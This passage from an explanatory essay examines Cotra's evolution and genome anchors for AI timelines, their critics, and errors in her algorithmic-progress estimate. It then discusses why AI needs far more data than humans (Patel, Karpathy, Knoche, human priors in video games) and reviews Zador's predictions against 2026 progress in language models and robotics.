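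By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considered evolution such an inefficient search that he would cut the anchor's weight to 3 per cent. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, similarly calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. How far to lower the evolution-based estimate is uncertain, but lowering it is easier to defend, since trained systems already recognise objects and control movement after far less computation than evolution used to produce the same abilities.

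### The genome anchor

The genome anchor gives an AI one parameter for each byte of the human genome. Cotra's motive for it is close to Zador's reasoning. Evolution searched among small genomes that build large brains, not among all possible large brains, and human researchers might manage something similar. The estimate has four parts:

1. The model has 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, because the genome holds 750 megabytes.
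2. It needs somewhere between one data point per parameter, or 7.5 × 10⁸, and about 2 × 10¹⁰. The higher figure comes from Cotra's rule for how data requirements grow, 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.
3. Each data point takes about five years of experience, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. Natural selection judges a genome over something like a generation, and Cotra assumed that training would need equally slow feedback.
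4. The model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, like the models in her neural network anchors.

Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP with the lower data requirement and about 3 × 10³⁴ with the higher. Cotra used ranges of values throughout, and her median was 3 × 10³³. The long delay before feedback affects the result as much as the genome does. With feedback after one second, the same model would need about 160 million times less compute.

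Taken literally, the genome anchor means that researchers would design a network with about 400,000 times fewer parameters than an ordinary one of the same speed. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon, or that existing training methods would work on such a network. The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues do not remove this doubt, because the compression ratios were far smaller and the researchers had to keep training the large network to find its short code.

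Cotra preferred a looser interpretation, in which the network has the usual number of parameters and the genome's size indicates only how much of its learning requires years of feedback. She was sceptical of this as well, and applied it to the mouse genome, which is about as large as the human one. If the mouse genome's size determined the cost of training a small network to learn a new video game within an hour, as a person can, that training would have cost between two and three million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn this way, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

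Byrnes, who believes that most of the brain learns from scratch, rejected the comparison between the genome and a trained model's parameters. In his view, the genome corresponds to the learning algorithm and its settings, and an adult's synapses correspond to the trained parameters. One human life is then like a complete training run, whereas in Cotra's version it is like a single trial within a run. An adult knows far more than the genome can hold, so the genome's size cannot indicate how many parameters a trained model needs.

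In Byrnes's comparison, the compute required is that of one lifetime multiplied by the number of attempts needed to get the settings right. He guessed 10 to 100 attempts but admitted that he had no particular basis for the number. The requirement would then be only one or two orders of magnitude above the lifetime anchor. Another reader of Cotra's draft estimated that a requirement in this range, with her other assumptions unchanged, would imply roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2035.

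Byrnes's low estimate also assumes that people can work out a learning algorithm as good as the brain's by thinking and running small experiments. Cotra considered this unlikely because the standard training algorithm had been in use for decades and its data requirements had not fallen much. She expected that researchers would have to find a better learner by training one, as evolution did, and that this would require long feedback loops. The size of the genome does not indicate whether Byrnes or Cotra is right about this.

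### How much the anchors mattered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the method entirely. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation obsolete before anyone reached the required compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, he reluctantly offered an anchor of his own, placing the compute needed for training somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. He expected new methods to move AI away from blind search and towards the way a child extracts information from experience. That range covers 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to be of much use for predicting a date. Karnofsky answered sceptics in a follow-up post titled *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

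In his 2026 review, Alexander found that the choice of anchor had made little difference. He considered the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with feedback over hours to days, the most plausible. Using it alone barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. In 2022, he had changed the weights and several assumptions about growth and spending, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

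Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured improvement was about threefold a year. She relied mainly on a single study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, and adjusted the rate downwards. She said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study was a poor guide because progress is slower on old, easy benchmarks than at the frontier.

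Effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by a little over five years at the slower rate and by about three at the faster rate. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the model's estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

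Alexander could not tell whether the anchors had done well or been lucky. If quite different sets of anchors lead to similar dates, an accurate date is weak evidence for any one set. His verdict on Yudkowsky was mixed. The paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not come by 2026, but his expectation of AI well before 2050 had held up much better than Cotra's median.

Some later models kept Cotra's method for setting the requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE as examples. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps the idea of effective compute but sets the threshold differently. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their model originally used the research organisation METR's time horizons, which measure how long a programming task an AI can complete, based on the time it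 would take a person. In August 2026 they added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

In November the group moved its forecast for an AI that could replace the best human researchers to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to METR's estimate that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This estimate measures AI systems and the companies that build them, not brains, genomes or evolutionary history.

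## Whether evolution explains why AI needs more data than people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million between birth and adulthood. Companies train the largest language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so a million is near the top of the range.

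The gap in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, extends beyond text. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience as training.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

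A common reply is that people had a long training run too, in the form of their ancestors' evolution. On this view, most of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, make up for the model's lack of that evolutionary history.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote in an October 2025 post reproduced by MarketNews that "pretraining is our crappy evolution." He argued that nobody is going to rerun evolution, but a network with billions of parameters needs a rich training signal from somewhere. Internet documents provide one, so later training doesn't have to start from nothing.

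He defended the idea that month in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so Karpathy concluded that evolution must have some way of encoding a network's weights in DNA, though he had no idea how. Patel objected that DNA has no room for every synapse and that evolution seemed more like finding the algorithm that learns during life. Karpathy largely conceded, agreeing that DNA does not store the weights themselves, and spoke of "miraculous compression" and of learning algorithms that take over after birth.

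Karpathy also said that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds circuits that let it work out patterns from the text in front of it. He would like to strip out much of the knowledge and keep the rest, which he calls the "cognitive core". This distinction helps his analogy, because evolution could not have supplied most of a language model's knowledge, such as the rules of Python.

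### Whether a model would fit in a genome

Patel's essay repeats his objection with numbers. He writes that the genome is 3 gigabytes and the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have passed on anything like their parameters. He thinks evolution found good loss functions and settings for learning, as Marblestone suggests, and that the equivalent of training parameters happens within a lifetime.

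Patel does not work out the size of the mismatch, but the calculation is short. He puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, and each parameter commonly takes up two bytes:

5 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 10,000 gigabytes

The model is about 13,000 times larger than the genome's 0.75 gigabytes, or about 6,700 times larger if each parameter takes one byte. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome counts one byte per base, four times what a base can carry, so correcting it widens the gap and strengthens his case.

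Even so, a factor of roughly 10,000 does not settle the question, since Shuvaev and colleagues achieved about 3,500-fold compression on a single video game. But nobody has shown that a model that can converse, write programs and prove theorems could keep those abilities after anything close to 10,000-fold compression.

In the interview, Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 can store only about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. At that rate, the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits would correspond to about 86 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of the total. If evolution had stored the same kind of information as pretraining does, people would have only a small head start. People therefore probably don't inherit the equivalent of a whole pretrained model, but they could still inherit a much better learning rule, which might take few bits to store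 and save an enormous amount of data.

### Learning one more skill

Patel also has an answer that does not depend on the genome. If pretraining made up for evolution, a pretrained model should pick up a new skill about as easily as an educated person, and he says it does not. AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The recruiters Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. A student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

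This is a better objection to Karpathy's analogy than the size of the genome, but the evidence for it is loose. Patel relies on job advertisements and the data industry's revenue, which don't show how little data a model could learn from. Models can also learn quickly within a single session. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once. Unlike people, though, the model normally loses what it learned when the session ends.

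If Patel is right, pretraining is a poor substitute for whatever evolution provided. Evolution might still explain much of the difference in how much data AI and people need, because an inherited learning algorithm that works better than current methods would also help people learn new skills quickly.

### Priors and lifetime experience

Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. He writes that people who seem to learn to drive in 30 hours are adapting to driving after about two decades of learning about the world. He attributes human efficiency to priors, lifetime experience, brain size and model-based learning, in which a learner builds an internal model of the world and practises inside it.

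Knoche does not treat evolution as a sufficient explanation, since whatever it contributed has to fit into the genome and do some specific job. He describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that shows how compact a useful prior might be. Before giving a language model any language, they trained it on 160 million tokens from simulated grids whose cells changed according to simple random rules. The model then learned ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. A short program can generate such grids, so a small genome could in principle supply a prior of this kind, but the gain is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap.

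The best evidence that people rely on priors comes from a video game experiment. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues asked people to guide a character past spikes and enemies to a key and then to a door, without telling them the goal. They changed the game's appearance or controls but kept its underlying structure, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

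| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
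| Plain blocks, hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Players benefited from knowing what a key or a spike is, but they benefited more from treating distinct objects as worth exploring. When all the cues were hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game to check that the altered games were not simply harder to see. Hiding the meaning of objects, hiding the objects among dummies, or disguising the empty space made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has visual similarity built in as a prior.

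Priors do not seem to account for the whole human advantage. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about four million. People spent 20 minutes on the fully disguised game, or about 65,000 presses at a similar rate. Even without most of their visual cues, they needed about 60 times fewer presses than the agent had needed on the smaller game, and they were playing a game too large for agents of the time to solve. They may have learned faster, or relied on priors that the disguise left intact, such as the expectation that things fall.

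The experiment cannot show where the priors came from, because all the players had years of life experience. Some priors, such as the knowledge that keys open doors, must be learned. The idea of an object is a better candidate for an innate prior, since infants expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by about two months. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors that mattered most in the game are also the ones that appear earliest in childhood. But a two-month-old has already been awake for more than a million seconds, and early learning would produce the same order. Separating innate priors from learned ones would require comparing individuals with and without the relevant experience, as in the fostering of burrowing mice.

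### What blind and deafblind people add

Knoche counts sensory experience as training data. He estimates that a child receives about 300 terabytes of information through the eyes by the age of 12, while the text used to train a leading open model takes up about 80 terabytes. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a frontier model's training data. There is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

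Blind people offer a more direct test. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, yet people blind from birth are about as intelligent as everyone else, and he says the same of deafblind people. If people learned efficiently because they receive so much sensory data, losing nearly all of it should severely impair their thinking. It does not, which counts strongly against using visual data to close the gap between how much data people and AI need.

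Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no measurement to support this, and a child in a signing household can have conversations all day.

These cases suggest that a modest amount of experience is enough for a human brain, because of its priors, its learning algorithm or both. They do not show that the remaining ability is innate. A deafblind child still explores objects by touch, moves through space and learns language from other people. The child might inherit the idea of a solid object or learn it through touch.

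### Brain size and imagined practice

The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times as many as the parameters in Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to this relationship, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between N and D to minimize L, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. This would allow D to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

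Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that no increase in size can make current models as efficient as people. The lowest estimate of the text gap is 50,000-fold, and a factor of 8.5 would still leave a gap of almost 6,000-fold. The formula describes one kind of network, however, so a brain may follow a different curve.

Network size could matter more in driving. Knoche points out that the computer in a current Tesla can hold about 32 billion small parameters, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. He gives about 60 per cent odds that a much larger network, using an existing model-based method, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes doubts that any existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds.

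Knoche is referring to EfficientZero V2, a method that learns to predict what will happen in a game and plans with those predictions. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 games. It did very badly on some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where people score about 70,000.

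Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count toward the amount of experience a system needs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. He thinks that number would still matter even if all but a hundred of the games had taken place inside the program's own model. He is right if the aim is to compare how machines and people learn, but imagined practice is still useful to an engineer who is short of real data, however much of it the system needs.

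### From sample efficiency to timelines

Forecasters draw different conclusions from the gap. Byrnes thinks much better algorithms remain to be found, and that a single consumer gaming chip might be enough to train an AI with human abilities from scratch. Human brains show that more data-efficient learning is possible, but they don't show that it takes little computation, because a learner can save data by doing more computation on each example. Knoche expects most improvements to work this way. Byrnes says his single-chip estimate rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does.

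Yarrow Bouchard considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, very unlikely within five to ten years, partly because of this gap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency as one of six basic problems that nobody knows how to solve, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. By Bouchard's figures, the StarCraft program AlphaStar studied 971,000 human games and then practised for 60,000 years of game time. Bouchard also says that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems, but AI has produced new mathematical proofs, which are hard to reconcile with no progress on generalisation.

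Patel accepts the inefficiency but argues that it may not matter commercially. It would not be worth training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A billion-dollar training run divided among ten billion sessions adds ten cents to each. This works for common tasks, where companies can collect examples in advance, but less well for jobs where new problems keep coming up. Patel counts software engineering among those jobs and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

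AI researchers might still solve the problem of sample efficiency themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of human data would slow AI-driven progress without stopping it from accelerating. If successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, and the shortage makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each is still quicker than the one before. The conclusion depends on the shortage slowing every stage by the same proportion, which nobody has been able to test.

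### Zador's predictions in late 2026

In his 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*, Zador wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He added that they were even further from the abilities of simple animals, and that scaling up existing methods alone seemed unlikely to reach them.

The comparison with a four-year-old is out of date for language and reasoning. Models write fluently in many languages, and in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was found with AI. A month earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* had refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. An Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams strengthened it. Companies got this far by enlarging their networks and adding reinforcement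 learning and large amounts of expert data, though Zador's paper had already counted reinforcement learning among the classic methods.

Zador also proposed mouse-level intelligence as the sensible next goal for AI, and thought human intelligence was perhaps only a small step beyond it. He argued that language and reason evolved recently, so they might be easy to add once AI had a mouse's abilities. He may have been right that abstract thought is easier than it looks, but AI became capable of advanced mathematics without first acquiring a mouse's ability to move around and fend for itself.

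Zador's example of a task beyond machines was loading a dishwasher. The robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot doing this in a September 2025 demonstration, but dependable housework is much harder. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's later results from 30 homes its robots had not seen before. The robots completed 56 per cent of trials in tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. More data is clearly helping, but no child's upbringing requires spending on this scale.

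Robots do better at a single task in a fixed place. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, where a robot from Gobano Robotics succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, by the company's count, and worked at 68 per cent of a human's pace. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that DYNA Robotics says its robot loads washers and chops vegetables without human help, and that hotels and restaurants already use the company's technology.

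Other home robots still depend on people. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), remote operators control the humanoids that clean a reporter's flat. Tau, which employs the operators, sells the service cheaply to collect training data. Experts told CBS News in August 2026 that wider adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). Zador's doubts about scaling have therefore held up better for physical skills than for language, though progress in 2026 was quick.

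Zador's boldest claim was that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. An aeroplane flies faster than any bird, he wrote, but cannot swoop from a tree to catch a mouse. Whether language models are counterexamples depends partly on what counts as brain-like. Karpathy compares the transformer, the network design behind them, to a piece of cortex, because it can learn from text, sound or video. But the transformer is unlike a brain in most other respects, so its success in mathematics is strong evidence against Zador's claim in that field. Language models needed tens of thousands of times more text than any mathematician has read, however, so a brain-like design may still be necessary for learning as quickly as a person does.
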